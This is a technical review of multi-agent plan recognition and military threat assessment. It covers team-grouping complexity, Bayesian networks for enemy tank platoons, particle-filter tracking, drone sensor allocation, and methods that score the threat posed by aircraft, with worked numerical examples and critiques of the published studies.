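The systems for thefts, football and car parks all rely on a designer to specify which roles belong together. Often the observer has to discover these groupings too. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), who study how to recognise teams and goals jointly, give the example of two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings. The drones may be surveying the area together, pursuing separate goals or coordinating an attack. If an agent working alone counts as a team, six agents can form teams in 203 ways and ten agents in 115,975. The teams may also change during the observation.

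Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle formalised the problem of recognising plans that involve several agents. The observations form a table with a row for each time step, a column for each agent and an action in each cell. Each plan in the library is a smaller table with a column for each team member. A plan fits wherever its actions appear in consecutive rows, using any agents' columns in any order. Each plan also has a value. The task is to choose plans and place them in the table so that every observed action belongs to exactly one plan and the total value is as high as possible.

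Suppose four soldiers advance in pairs, with one moving while the other covers, as in the plan that Huber and colleagues used:

| | Soldier 1 | Soldier 2 | Soldier 3 | Soldier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Move | Cover | Move | Cover |
| Step 2 | Cover | Move | Cover | Move |

If this is the only plan in the library, the observer knows what the soldiers are doing but not which of them are working together. Soldier 1 may be working with soldier 2 and soldier 3 with soldier 4, or soldier 1 with soldier 4 and soldier 2 with soldier 3. Both pairings account for every action and have the same value. Ten soldiers moving in this way could form 120 different sets of pairs. The distances between the soldiers would probably show which pairing is correct, but the table contains only actions.

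Banerjee and colleagues prove that finding the best answer is NP-complete in general. This means a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method of finding one stays fast for every large case. The proof starts from exact cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given a set of items and a list of groups of those items, the task is to choose groups so that each item is in exactly one chosen group.

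Exact cover can be turned into plan recognition by making each item an agent with a different sequence of actions, and each group a team plan that contains its members' sequences. A set of team plans that explains every agent exactly once is then an exact cover, so any fast method for recognising the plans would also solve exact cover quickly. The recognition problem remains NP-complete even if all the plans are for teams of three.

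The problem is much easier with a single agent and the same kind of library, because the program only has to cut one sequence into known pieces. The difficulty therefore comes from grouping the agents. *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) shows that if the number of agents is fixed, the time needed grows only polynomially with the length of the recording and the size of the library. If the number of agents can grow, the problem is NP-complete even for a single time step. A long recording of three vehicles could thus be easier to analyse than one snapshot of a large crowd.

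Knowing which agents could be working together helps in recognising their plans. *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2011) gives fast methods for teams that don't change, provided that teams have at most two members or that the possible links between agents form a simple pattern, such as a star, in which every other agent is linked only to a central one. Military units have a structure of this general kind, since platoons belong to companies. Once agents can change teams, however, the problem is NP-complete again, even if the links form a single chain.

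These results describe the worst case, and many real cases are easier. Banerjee and colleagues' program abandons a partial answer when no way of completing it could beat the best answer found so far. In tests on 2,400 random problems with 20 agents and 100 time steps, this tended to save more work when there were more solutions to search. The program must still first list every place where each plan could fit. Banerjee and Kraemer (2011), in *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, avoid this by generating possible fits only as the search needs them. Their method did better than the earlier one at recognising teams that stack blocks and teams of computer intruders.

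Noise is a more serious obstacle to using this formulation in surveillance. A plan has to match the observed actions exactly, so one false report can rule out the correct plan, as it can in Geib and colleagues' algorithm. Every action also has to belong to some plan in the library, so the formulation cannot account for incidental actions, such as a soldier stopping to tie his bootlace.

### Teams that split and recruit

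Sukthankar and Sycara (2008), in *Robust and Efficient Plan Recognition for Dynamic Multi-agent Teams*, had already looked for a practical way to handle teams whose membership changes. Their plan library is a hierarchy with two extra kinds of step: a "split", where part of a team leaves to carry out its own task, and a "recruit", where a team that needs more members waits until other agents become free. The observer can see that a team has shrunk or grown, but cannot see either step directly.

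Suppose a column of six vehicles halts behind a ridge, and two then drive towards a river. Before any observations arrive, a plan recognition program builds a table of the plans that allow a group to leave a halted team and begin by driving. When the two vehicles leave, the program looks up this combination and discards every plan not listed. A second table does the same for consecutive actions by one team. In simulations, recognition time grew in proportion to the size of the plan library without the tables, but stayed almost constant with both.

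Observations can be wrong here too. Sukthankar and Sycara cite error rates of 5% to 40% for systems that recognise human activities from cameras or position data. When observations are noisy, they therefore rank the plans by how many of the observed changes each one allows, and examine the highest-ranked first. They tested this on libraries of 100 plans, replacing up to half of the observations with random ones. With half replaced, the correct plan had an average rank of 5.2.

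When a tenth of the observations were replaced, the standard deviation of the correct plan's rank was only 1.2, but when half were replaced it was 12.4. With half replaced, some of the 100 trials must have ranked the correct plan well below tenth, so a program that examined only the top ten would have missed it. Sukthankar and Sycara's conclusion that the correct plan reliably appears in the top 10, even with severe noise, is therefore too optimistic. The plans were random, and the researchers expect real plans to have more distinctive patterns, which would make the method work better.

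The method also requires the observer to know who is in each team at each moment. The observations have the form "these four vehicles are moving in formation", so the program can follow changes in membership without discovering the teams itself. Spacing may be enough to identify teams of vehicles on an open road, but accomplices in a crowd have good reason to keep apart.

### One planner for all the agents

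*An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, by Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith, extends Ramírez and Geffner's use of planners to several agents. The observer describes what each agent can do and how long each action takes, and a planner works out how the agents could reach each possible goal together. The method doesn't need a library of team plans. In one example, truck drivers have to wait for hoist operators to load crates, so the waiting would be hard to explain if each driver were analysed separately.

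The observations are facts about the world, such as "the red truck is at the first depot", and some may be missing or false. The planner can either explain each observation or discard it. Discarding one adds a penalty to the length of the plan, ten times the penalty for including an action that nobody saw. Because the planner searches for short plans, it will discard a faulty sensor reading when explaining it would require a long and complicated plan.

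Shvo and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the probabilities. The first uses Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference, with time in place of cost. The second uses a planner to generate ten different plans and checks which goals they serve. The third generates a few plans for every possible goal. The table gives the total number of problems each method finished within 30 minutes across four artificial worlds, whether or not its answer was right.

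| Method | Reliable observations | Missing or false observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost difference | 44 of 76 | 414 of 836 |
| Ten different plans | 48 of 76 | 563 of 836 |
| A few plans for each goal | 67 of 76 | 723 of 836 |

When the observations were reliable and the cost-difference method finished, it was the most likely to rank the true goal first. It also identified the goals of individual agents in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the world, whereas guessing among the four possible goals would have been right 25% of the time. However, it failed to finish nearly half of the problems, so it would be of limited use to someone who has to decide within minutes. The third method is a better choice when the data is poor.

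In this approach, the observer chooses a set of agents and the program infers the goals to which they contribute, so the program does not identify teams either. Shvo and colleagues illustrate this with three people cooking dinner. Ann makes pasta sauce, and Bob cuts vegetables for his salad and for her sauce. The program therefore attributes the sauce to Bob as well as to Ann, which Shvo and colleagues call generous. This is harmless in the example, but in threat assessment the program could attribute an attack to a driver who delivered fuel to the attackers without knowing what it was for.

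### Learning how teams behave

Other researchers have tried to identify the teams and their goals at the same time. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)*, by Argenta and Doyle (2016), does this with a planner, in a world where teams of agents stack blocks. Discarding unpromising hypotheses early limited the planning to about one new plan per goal at each time step.

Thomas and colleagues replace the planner with learned behaviour. Their method, MAGR-BB, published in June 2026, first trains a neural network to stack blocks in teams by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success). The network takes the state of the world, a team and a goal, and gives the probability of each action a team member might take next. To recognise a team, the program enters a possible team and goal and checks the probabilities the network gives for the actions the agents took.

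The test has four agents in two teams of two. Each team has its own seven blocks and aims to build a particular stack of two, three or four of them, which gives 1,092 possible goals per team. There are three ways to pair four agents, and each pair can work with either set of blocks, so there are six possible groupings. Combining these with both teams' goals gives 6 × 1,092², or 7,154,784, hypotheses at every step.

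MAGR-BB does not have to build most of the hypotheses. It scores a hypothesis by adding the logarithms of the action probabilities, so a perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction has a negative score. A hypothesis's score is also the sum of its two teams' scores, so the program can score each team with each goal separately, which takes only 13,104 scores per step, and then combine the results.

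Branch and bound reduces the work further by discarding a whole set of hypotheses when none of them can be good enough. Suppose the program keeps a list of the ten best hypotheses, and the tenth has a score of −12. In another grouping, the best goals for the two teams score −9 and −8. No hypothesis in that grouping can score above −17, so the program can discard all 1.2 million at once. Each new observation can only lower a score or leave it the same, so the program often doesn't need to update the scores of a grouping that was already too low.

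At the last step, MAGR-BB built 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7.15 million and found the same ten best as a full search. But it ran only 2.4 to 2.9 times faster than the full search. The full search in this comparison also scored each team separately, and branch and bound reduced the number of those scores by only between 39% and about 50%.

The program identified the right teams and goals by the end of every test, even when some of the agents' actions were random. The table shows how many steps it needed on average.

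| Chance that a step is random | Teams identified | Teams and goals identified | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

The perfect accuracy comes from only five runs at each noise level, and the program usually identified the goals when the agents had almost finished. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a stack of two blocks may be complete or the start of a taller one. Still, a guard who learned the goal of an attack this late would have little time to respond.

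The teams were also unusually easy to identify. Each team has its own blocks, so the block an agent picks up largely reveals its team. Two groups in a street or on a battlefield share the same space, so their positions would reveal much less. The observer in the test also sees every action and the complete state of the world.

Branch and bound scores each team separately, so a team's score must not depend on the other teams' goals. The method can therefore handle two groups that share a space but ignore each other's purposes, but not a group whose actions make sense only as a response to another group's goal, such as guards moving to block a column they believe is heading for the bridge.

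## How are the plans of military units estimated?

An observer who knows how an army is organised can more easily work out which units are acting together. Nine tanks could form teams in 21,147 ways, but there are only 280 ways to divide them into three platoons of three. A company commander's orders also shape what all three platoons do, so evidence about one platoon helps the observer estimate what the others are doing.

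Military researchers took up plan recognition early. Azarewicz and colleagues described their 1986 prototype, developed at the US Naval Air Development Center, as an aid for airborne decision makers, who had too much data and too little time to work out what enemy platforms were doing. Their model was hierarchical and used a "blackboard", a shared store of partial conclusions that the different parts of a program read and add to. For example, one part might record that a radar contact is a bomber, and another might use that conclusion to suggest a mission.

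The designers were still working on extensions to handle uncertain events, and goals that remain unclear while several hypotheses are open. Both are common in air combat. A Doppler radar detects aircraft by their movement towards or away from it, so a pilot can disappear from an opponent's screen by turning side-on. The opponent then has to infer the turn from the loss of the signal.

### Companies, platoons and tanks

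About two decades later, Swedish researchers built their models around this uncertainty. According to the thesis *Knowledge representation and stocastic multi-agent plan recognition*, Sweden was then studying "Network Based Defence", its counterpart to the American idea of linking sensors and forces through a shared network. Such a network produces far more data than a commander can read, and plan recognition was meant to condense that data.

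*Realisation of a Bridge between High-Level Information Need and Sensor Management* (Suzić and Johansson, 2004) describes a dynamic Bayesian network for an enemy company of three tank platoons, each with three tanks. Each level has its own set of plans. The company's plan influences the platoons' plans, which influence what the tanks do.

Evidence passes between the levels, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the probability that the company is attacking is 0.2. A platoon attacks with probability 0.8 if its company is attacking and 0.1 if it isn't, so the initial probability that any given platoon is attacking is 0.24. If the observer establishes that the first platoon is attacking, the probability of a company attack rises to 0.16 / 0.24, or 0.67. The probability that the second platoon is attacking also rises, to 0.57, even though the observer has no direct evidence about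 it. If the observer then finds that the second platoon is attacking too, the probability of a company attack rises to 0.94.

Sensors report positions and movements, but the network uses categories such as "short time to impact". Suzić and Johansson convert the sensor data into these categories with fuzzy sets, which let a value belong to a category to some degree. If a platoon would take 20 minutes to reach the defended town, that time might count as 0.7 short and 0.3 long. The program then enters these degrees into the network as subjective probabilities.

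This is convenient, but it confuses how short the time is with how certain the observer is. Here 0.7 means that 20 minutes is fairly short, not that anyone is 70% sure of it. An observer who could not tell whether the platoon was five minutes or an hour away might also enter 0.7, but the town would need to prepare differently for that than for a platoon known to be 20 minutes away.

The network also had only one node, "force balance", to represent the capabilities of both sides and the strategic value of an attack. Suzić and Johansson hoped to replace it with something better, possibly drawn from game theory.

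### A network for each situation

A Bayesian network designed for one company of three platoons does not fit a force of two companies and an artillery battery. Suzić (2005), in *A generic model of tactical plan recognition for threat assessment*, proposed multi-entity Bayesian networks to solve this. The designer writes small network fragments containing blanks, and a program copies them and fills in the blanks to suit the situation.

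For example, one fragment could describe how the plan of unit X depends on the plan of the unit above it. Others could describe how X's plan affects its position and speed, and how its position affects what a sensor reports. When the observer learns of a fourth platoon, the program makes another copy of each fragment with that platoon in place of X, so the designer doesn't have to draw a new network.

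Suzić also proposed an ontology so that the copies fit together. It is an agreed list of the kinds of things in the model and the relations between them, so "platoon" means the same in every fragment. His model also includes explicit utilities, which represent what an outcome is worth to the agent. A fragment with utilities could make an attack on a bridge more probable when the enemy needs the bridge, whereas a fixed prior would stay the same.

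Suzić argues that fragments enlarge the range of hypotheses and can express many kinds of unit structure. But they do this by recombining what a designer has already written, so a new tactic needs a new fragment. Copying a fragment also copies its mistakes. If the fragment for platoons gives the wrong probability that attackers leave the road, the error appears in all nine platoons, and their apparent agreement could make the observer more confident in the wrong estimate.

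Others were building similar models at the time. *Implementation and integration of a Bayesian Network for prediction of tactical intention* (Johansson and Falkman, 2006) describes a Bayesian network connected to a simulator of ground targets. (This is Fredrik Johansson, not Suzić's co-author Ronnie Johansson.) *Use of Bayesian Belief Networks for Enemy Course of Action Assessment* (Brosnan, 2006) considers using such networks to judge what an enemy would do at the tactical level.

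### Platoons that nobody can see

Enemy units spend much of their time out of sight. Suzić and Johansson measured how this affects estimates of an enemy's plans in a simulation where an enemy company stands still, perhaps for lack of fuel, and then sets off towards a defended town. They estimated the probability of an attack with the company always in view, with only three observers, and with only one. All the estimates agreed while the company stood still. Once it moved, the estimate was too low for a while with three observers, and for even longer with one.

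They also proposed a measure of this loss. For each plan, the program adds up the gap between the ideal estimate and the actual one over time, then multiplies it by a penalty for how critical the plan is. It sums the results over all plans. If the ideal probability of attack is 0.7 and the actual estimate is 0.3 for ten time steps, the gap adds up to 4, and a penalty of 5 makes the loss for that plan 20. An estimate that is too high by the same amount would count equally. That seems wrong for a town under threat, where a warning ten steps late would probably be worse than a false alarm lasting ten steps.

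Part of the problem was that the program kept its last plan estimate until a new report arrived, and the estimate could then jump. The program represented a platoon's possible positions by a circle that grew evenly until someone saw the platoon again, so it included places where tanks were very unlikely to be. A year later, Johansson and Suzić, in *Particle filter-based information acquisition for robust plan recognition*, replaced the circle with a particle filter. Each particle is one hypothesis about a platoon's position, direction and speed. At every time step, the program moves each particle as follows:

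1. It picks one of the defended units at random.
2. It finds the shortest route there over the terrain and notes the direction of the first stretch.
3. It combines that direction with the particle's current heading, giving both equal weight.
4. It moves the particle that way at its current speed, then shifts it to the easiest ground nearby.
5. It adds small random changes to the direction and speed.

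A particle heading east whose route starts to the north will move north-east, unless it can follow a nearby road. The pull towards the defended units stops the particles from wandering at random when reports are scarce. It also makes the tracking depend on a guess about the enemy's intentions.

When a report arrives, particles within a set distance of the reported position get full weight. Beyond that distance, the weight falls along a bell curve, and a small constant keeps it from reaching zero. The program then draws new particles in proportion to these weights. If two observers report the same platoon, the program multiplies the weights from both reports, which is right only if their errors are independent. If a report lies far from every particle, the program moves some of the particles to the reported position, assuming the report is correct.

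### One plan estimate for each position

The plan network needs one definite position and speed, but there are hundreds of particles, each with its own. Averaging them can give a position where the platoon could not be. Suppose the observer last saw a platoon at a fork, and 70 of 100 particles are now on the road to the town while 30 are on a road leading away. The average position is in a field between the roads.

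Johansson and Suzić instead draw a sample of particles and run the plan network separately for each. In the example, the network might give an attack a probability of 0.8 for positions on the first road and 0.1 for those on the second. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates shows how much the answer depends on where the platoon is. They call this robust plan recognition, after robust Bayesian analysis, in which a statistician replaces a single prior with a set of priors and examines how much the posteriors differ.

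The set soon becomes unmanageable, because each new estimate also depends on the previous one. With 100 sampled states, there would be 100 estimates after one step, 10,000 after two and a million after three. The program therefore condenses the set into one estimate before each new step. Johansson and Suzić tried two ways of doing this:

- The first takes the average, which here is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.
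- The second takes the single estimate with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that comes closest to treating all the plans as equally probable.

If the only plans are to attack or not to attack, the second method selects 0.8 over 0.1, because 0.8 is closer to 0.5 and therefore less certain. But if one stray particle in the field gave a probability of 0.5, the method would select 0.5 regardless of the other hundred particles. Averaging is better justified. If the particles fairly represent where the platoon may be, averaging their estimates is the correct way to calculate a probability when the position is unknown.

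The interval from lowest to highest is harder to interpret, because its width depends on how many particles the program samples. If one particle in a hundred sits on a forest track that leads straight to the town, a sample of 10 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such particle, and a sample of 200 has about an 87% chance. The larger sample is therefore more likely to produce a wide interval, even though the knowledge about the platoon is the same.

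### Where to send the drone

Johansson and Suzić use the plan estimates to decide where the sensors should look next. A defended unit gains little from knowing the exact plans of a platoon that can't reach it. For each sampled state, the program therefore calculates how threatening the platoon would be:

threat = min(max(company hostility, platoon hostility), closeness in time, impact)

All four quantities lie between 0 and 1. Hostility is the weighted sum of the plan probabilities, divided by the largest weight. Suppose an attack has a weight of 10, a march 4 and a defensive halt 1, and a platoon has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these plans. Its hostility is (5 + 1.2 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.64. If its company has a hostility of 0.79, the formula uses that higher figure, so a platoon that looks harmless by itself still counts as hostile when its company is attacking.

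If closeness in time is 0.5 and impact is 1, the threat is min(0.79, 0.5, 1) = 0.5. If the platoon comes nearer and closeness rises to 0.9, the threat becomes 0.79. If the platoon instead stays where it is and the observer becomes certain of an attack, the threat remains at 0.5, because it equals the smallest term. Two equally distant platoons can therefore have the same threat level even when one is much more likely to attack. Johansson and Suzić also set the impact to 1 for every platoon in their simulation, so this term had no effect.

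The program repeats the calculation for a sample of particles and records the mean and standard deviation. Here are two invented platoons with five samples each:

| | Threat in each sampled state | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Platoon B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

An observer would look first at platoon A if ranking by mean threat, but at B if ranking by spread, since a single sighting there could reveal either serious danger or hardly any. Johansson and Suzić allow either ranking and use the other figure to break near-ties. They ranked by the mean in their reported experiment, so they did not show which ranking gives better plan estimates.

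Each defended unit asks for information about every enemy platoon, and if two units ask about the same platoon, the program uses the higher priority. It handles the most urgent requests first, and for each one it picks the sensor with the best balance of observation quality, waiting time and cost. It can take a sensor away from a less urgent task. The sensors are drones, which are fast but observe less precisely because they keep a safe distance, and soldiers hidden near the road, who move slowly but report more precisely.

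A drone may take some time to arrive, and the platoon will have moved by then, so the program runs the particles forward to the expected time of arrival and draws the drone's waypoints from the predicted positions. Johansson and Suzić did not test how efficient these routes are.

The 2004 study shows how a drone changes targets. At first a company in the south has the highest threat level, which keeps rising while nobody sees the company, so the program sends the drone there. At about step 7, before the drone arrives, a soldier spots the company. Its threat level drops, and the drone turns towards one of two companies in the north. At about step 20 the drone observes both northern companies, their threat levels fall, and the drone heads south again.

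Suzić and Johansson say that this agrees with intuition, which is true for deciding where to send a drone. But the southern company was no less dangerous just after the soldier saw it than just before. Their "threat level" combined danger with uncertainty about the company's position, so it measured how urgently someone should look. An officer who used it to decide where to place his guns could be badly misled. The 2005 version partly avoids this problem by keeping the mean and the spread separate.

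### Nine platoons and one graph

The 2005 simulation had nine enemy platoons in three companies, two in the north and one in the south. Two defended units, one of them protecting a town, were between the northern and southern companies. Drones and soldiers provided the observations. Johansson and Suzić graph the estimated probability of attack by the southern company and compare it with an ideal estimate, which the same plan network produced from continual, accurate observations of every unit.

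Early on, both drones and soldiers were watching the company, and the estimate stayed close to the ideal with a narrow interval. As the probability of an attack rose, the sensors observed the company more, which kept the interval fairly small. Over the whole run, the average followed the ideal estimate better than the maximum-entropy method did.

By about step 80, the company was moving away from the defenders. Its probability of attack had fallen, so the sensors observed it less often. With few new reports, the motion model kept moving the particles towards the defended units, and in the last steps the interval no longer contained the ideal value. The interval could reflect only the possibilities in the motion model, which had no destination for a company that was leaving, so an observer could not have told from the interval that the ideal value was outside it.

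Johansson and Suzić suggest letting the particles' movement depend on the estimated plans. If the company seemed to be withdrawing, most of its particles would move away. That would probably have helped here, though it could also make a mistake worse. If the program wrongly estimated that a company was withdrawing, its particles would move away, the threat level would fall, and the drones that could have corrected the error would go elsewhere.

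This experiment shows that the parts work together and that the failure at the end has an understandable cause, but it can't show how often the system would be right. The ideal estimate is the plan network's output with perfect data, so if the network classifies a feint as an attack, the ideal estimate is wrong too, and the program counts as correct for matching it. The two ways of condensing the estimates were compared using only one company in one run. Johansson and Suzić acknowledge that evaluation is difficult because the system has many parameters and there was little in the literature to compare it with.

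A more informative test would run many scenarios in which the companies have different orders, including harmless ones, and score the estimates against those orders. It would also compare plan-driven sensing with a much simpler method, such as visiting each platoon in turn. Neither study made this comparison. The thesis *Knowledge representation and stocastic multi-agent plan recognition* describes its models as proofs of concept for recognising the behaviour of tank units, which fits the evidence.

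### When the enemy can see the observer

In the Swedish system, the cost of sending a drone includes things like fuel but not the risk that the enemy detects it. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, December 2025) includes the risk of detection. It simulates an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that has to learn what kind of threat it faces at each location while limiting its own exposure.

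In the basic test, the aircraft moves among 12 locations on a grid, each with one of three types of threat. A type is a pattern of behaviour, such as continuous radar use or passive listening, and is less informative than a plan. For each type, the aircraft has a model of what each of four sensing methods is likely to reveal and how likely each method is to expose the aircraft. It moves to a neighbouring location each time it senses, because staying in one place increases the risk.

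The aircraft starts with equal probabilities for the three types at every location and updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation. It rules out a type at a location when that type's probability falls below a threshold, and settles on one type when its probability is high enough. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the remaining types.

In an invented example, sensing mode A scores 6 against the first type of threat but −20 against the other two, which would detect the aircraft. Mode D scores 1 against all three. While all three types are possible, the planner uses D. Once it has ruled out the second and third, it switches to A. A planner that acts on the most probable type would switch to A if the first type led with a probability of 0.4, even though A's average score would then be −9.6.

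Choi and Li compared their planner with the impatient planner and with a cautious one that never removes a type from its list. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps. The total reward combines the information collected with penalties for exposure, costs, and a bonus for visiting neglected locations.

| Planner | Information collected | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes types as it learns | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
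| Acts on the most probable type | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Always assumes the worst | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The cautious planner was exposed more than twice as often as the learning planner. It always used mode D, the safest choice for an aircraft facing an unknown threat, but each type of threat had another mode that suited it better. In a longer test on a grid of the same size, the cautious planner had 365 exposures in 8,000 steps, the same rate as before. The learning planner had 103, so its rate fell by nearly half after the first 2,000 steps.

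The advantage depends on how easily the aircraft can distinguish the types. When Choi and Li used less regular probability distributions, the learning planner averaged 77 exposures in 3,000 steps, compared with 88 for the cautious planner and 109 for the impatient one. The total reward also depends on how heavily they chose to penalise exposure. In the first test, the impatient planner collected about 900 more units of information but had about 200 more exposures, a gain of between four and five units per extra exposure. Leaving aside the other terms in the reward, anyone willing to accept an exposure for four units of information would prefer the impatient planner.

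Both rival planners are also rather extreme, since one uses only the most probable type and the other doesn't use the probabilities at all. A planner that weighted each score by the probability of its type would be a more demanding comparison. In the invented example, it would switch from D to A once the probability of the first type reached about 0.81. It might switch sooner than a planner that waits until the other types have been removed from its list, but the study doesn't show which would do better.

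Choi and Li prove that the planner's expected performance is at least its worst-case value, provided that the true type is still on the list at every location. The rule for settling on a type can break that condition, because the planner never restores a type it has ruled out. If it settles at a probability of 0.95, up to one decision in twenty could be wrong, and later observations would not correct the error. The planner also updates its beliefs only from what it senses, not from whether it was detected, although detection is good evidence that a radar is on.

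The threats in these simulations don't make decisions, despite the word "adversarial" in the title. Each location keeps the same type throughout, which is always one of the three that the aircraft knows. A real radar crew could stay silent until the aircraft had settled on "passive listening", then switch the radar on. The planner would keep choosing its sensing mode as if the threat were passive, however often the radar detected the aircraft.

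## How is evidence about intent and capability turned into a threat level?

Each threat level applies to one observed agent and one asset the observer wants to protect. An aircraft circling an airbase may threaten the base but not a ship 200 km away, so ten aircraft and three defended assets make 30 pairs to rate. *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) rates each pair from 0 to 1 and separates this rating from risk, which it defines as the predicted loss.

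Officers usually want one ranked list of aircraft, so someone has to decide how to combine each aircraft's ratings against different assets. Suppose one aircraft rates 0.9 against the base and 0 against two other assets, while a second rates 0.4 against all three. The first aircraft ranks higher if the list uses each aircraft's highest rating, but lower if it uses the total.

### Capability, proximity and intent

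Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, sorts the usual cues into three families:

| Family | Question | Typical cues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Could it do damage? | Type of platform, weapons and their range, fuel |
| Proximity | Is it in a position to? | Distance, speed, closest point of approach |
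| Intent | Does it mean to? | Fire-control radar, manoeuvres, flight plan, reply to an identification signal, political climate |

Proximity covers the part of Steinberg's "opportunity" that radar can measure, but not factors such as how well the target is guarded. Hammond considers intent the hardest family to assess because it is largely subjective. Some cues belong to more than one family. Aircraft type, for example, affects both what an aircraft can do and how close it has to come to do it.

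The closest point of approach is the point at which the agent will be nearest to the asset if neither changes speed or direction. If r is the agent's position relative to the asset and v is its relative velocity, it will get there after a time of

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

Suppose an aircraft is 60 km west and 15 km north of a stationary ship, flying east at 15 km a minute. It will reach its closest point, 15 km north of the ship, in four minutes. Hammond adds the one minute it would take to turn there and fly straight at the ship, and calls the total of five minutes the "time before hit". The aircraft could reach the ship in only 4.1 minutes if it turned towards it now, and a missile would need less time.

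The radar-network study calculates threat from movement alone. A tracking program already has a probability distribution for the aircraft's position and speed, so it can calculate one for the threat value. But a hostile bomber and an airliner on the same path at the same speed would get the same value.

### Rules and rankings

According to Hammond, combat systems commonly use if-then rules drawn from military doctrine. In one of his examples, an aircraft that has no flight plan and has made no evasive manoeuvre is given a threat level of 3. Such rules are quick and easy to inspect, but each condition must be judged true or false, and sensors often don't provide enough information to do that.

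Fuzzy rules soften the boundaries, so an aircraft that crosses a 50 km line no longer jumps from one threat level to another. In the rule "if the aircraft is close and fast, the threat is high", "close" might hold to degree 0.7 and "fast" to degree 0.4. A common method applies the rule with the smaller degree, 0.4, and then blends the conclusions of all the rules into one score. As with the Swedish tank platoons, these degrees measure how well a description fits, not how sure anyone is.

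Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, combine fuzzy sets with two techniques from management science and apply them to simulated air defence. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare items in pairs, and the method turns their answers into weights. A technique called TOPSIS then ranks the aircraft. In its usual form it imagines one aircraft with the highest score present on every cue and another with the lowest, and gives each real aircraft the score

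(distance from the lowest) / (distance from the lowest + distance from the highest)

Suppose the experts make intent three times as important as proximity, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Aircraft A has 0.8 for intent and 0.2 for proximity, and aircraft B has 0.4 and 0.9. A's final score is 0.63 and B's is 0.37. If an airliner then appears with 0 for both cues, A's score rises to 0.77 and B's to 0.56, although neither has changed its behaviour. The scores rise because they are measured partly against the lowest value of each cue, which is now 0. An officer can use such a score to help decide which aircraft to deal with first, but not whether any of them is dangerous.

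### A Bayesian network by hand

Hammond works through a network with three yes-or-no variables: capability, hostile intent and threat. The probability that an aircraft is capable is 0.9. A capable aircraft is hostile with probability 0.7, and an incapable one with probability 0.2. The designer also supplies the probability of a threat for each combination of capability and intent.

| Capable | Hostile | Probability of the combination | Probability of "threat" | Product |
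|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.630 |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| No | No | 0.08 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

The products add up to 0.661, so the aircraft is a threat with probability 66.1%. If the observer learns that it is hostile, only the two hostile rows remain, and the probability becomes 0.634 / 0.65, or 0.98. If the observer learns that it is not hostile, the probability falls to 0.027 / 0.35, or 0.08. When the observer doesn't know whether the aircraft is hostile, the network averages over both possibilities, whereas a strict rule could not produce a result.

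These figures imply that 65% of aircraft are hostile. If only 1% of both capable and incapable aircraft were hostile, the probability of a threat would fall to about 0.098. Nine-tenths of that would come from aircraft that are capable but not hostile, because the designer gave them a 0.1 chance of being a "threat". That 0.1 is hard to interpret. It may allow for accidents or for aircraft that turn hostile later, or it may just express unease about armed aircraft.

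Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, built a fuller network for air defence. They based its design on a review of the cues and algorithms that other researchers had proposed, and used a Bayesian network so that the system could handle imperfect observations. They analysed its performance on a synthetic scenario. They also compared Bayesian networks with fuzzy rules, found advantages and drawbacks in both, and thought a hybrid was promising.

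### Leaving room for "unknown"

The network above has to divide all of the probability between "hostile" and "not hostile". Belief functions also let the observer give some weight to "hostile or not hostile", which amounts to "unknown". The weights are called masses and add up to 1.

Suppose source A gives 0.6 to "hostile" and 0.4 to "unknown", while source B gives 0.5 to "not hostile" and 0.5 to "unknown". Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying every mass from A by every mass from B:

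| | B: not hostile (0.5) | B: unknown (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A: hostile (0.6) | Contradiction, 0.30 | Hostile, 0.30 |
| A: unknown (0.4) | Not hostile, 0.20 | Unknown, 0.20 |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the other products by what is left, 0.7. The result is 0.43 for "hostile", 0.29 for "not hostile" and 0.29 for "unknown". Belief in "hostile" is therefore 0.43. Its upper bound, called plausibility, is 0.71, because the unknown part might turn out to be hostile too. In general,

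m(S) = Σ m₁(X) × m₂(Y) / (1 − K), summed over all X and Y whose overlap is S

where K is the total of the contradictory products. The rule assumes that the two sources are independent.

Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, use belief functions in a network of 13 variables for air-to-air combat. Three of the relationships are sums:

- Threat (0 to 10) = hostile intent (0 to 6) + capability (0 to 4).
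- Hostile intent = evasive manoeuvre + 2 × fire-control radar + countermeasures + political climate + non-friendly. Each of these is 0 or 1.
- Capability = weapon range (0 to 2) + imminence of attack (0 to 2).

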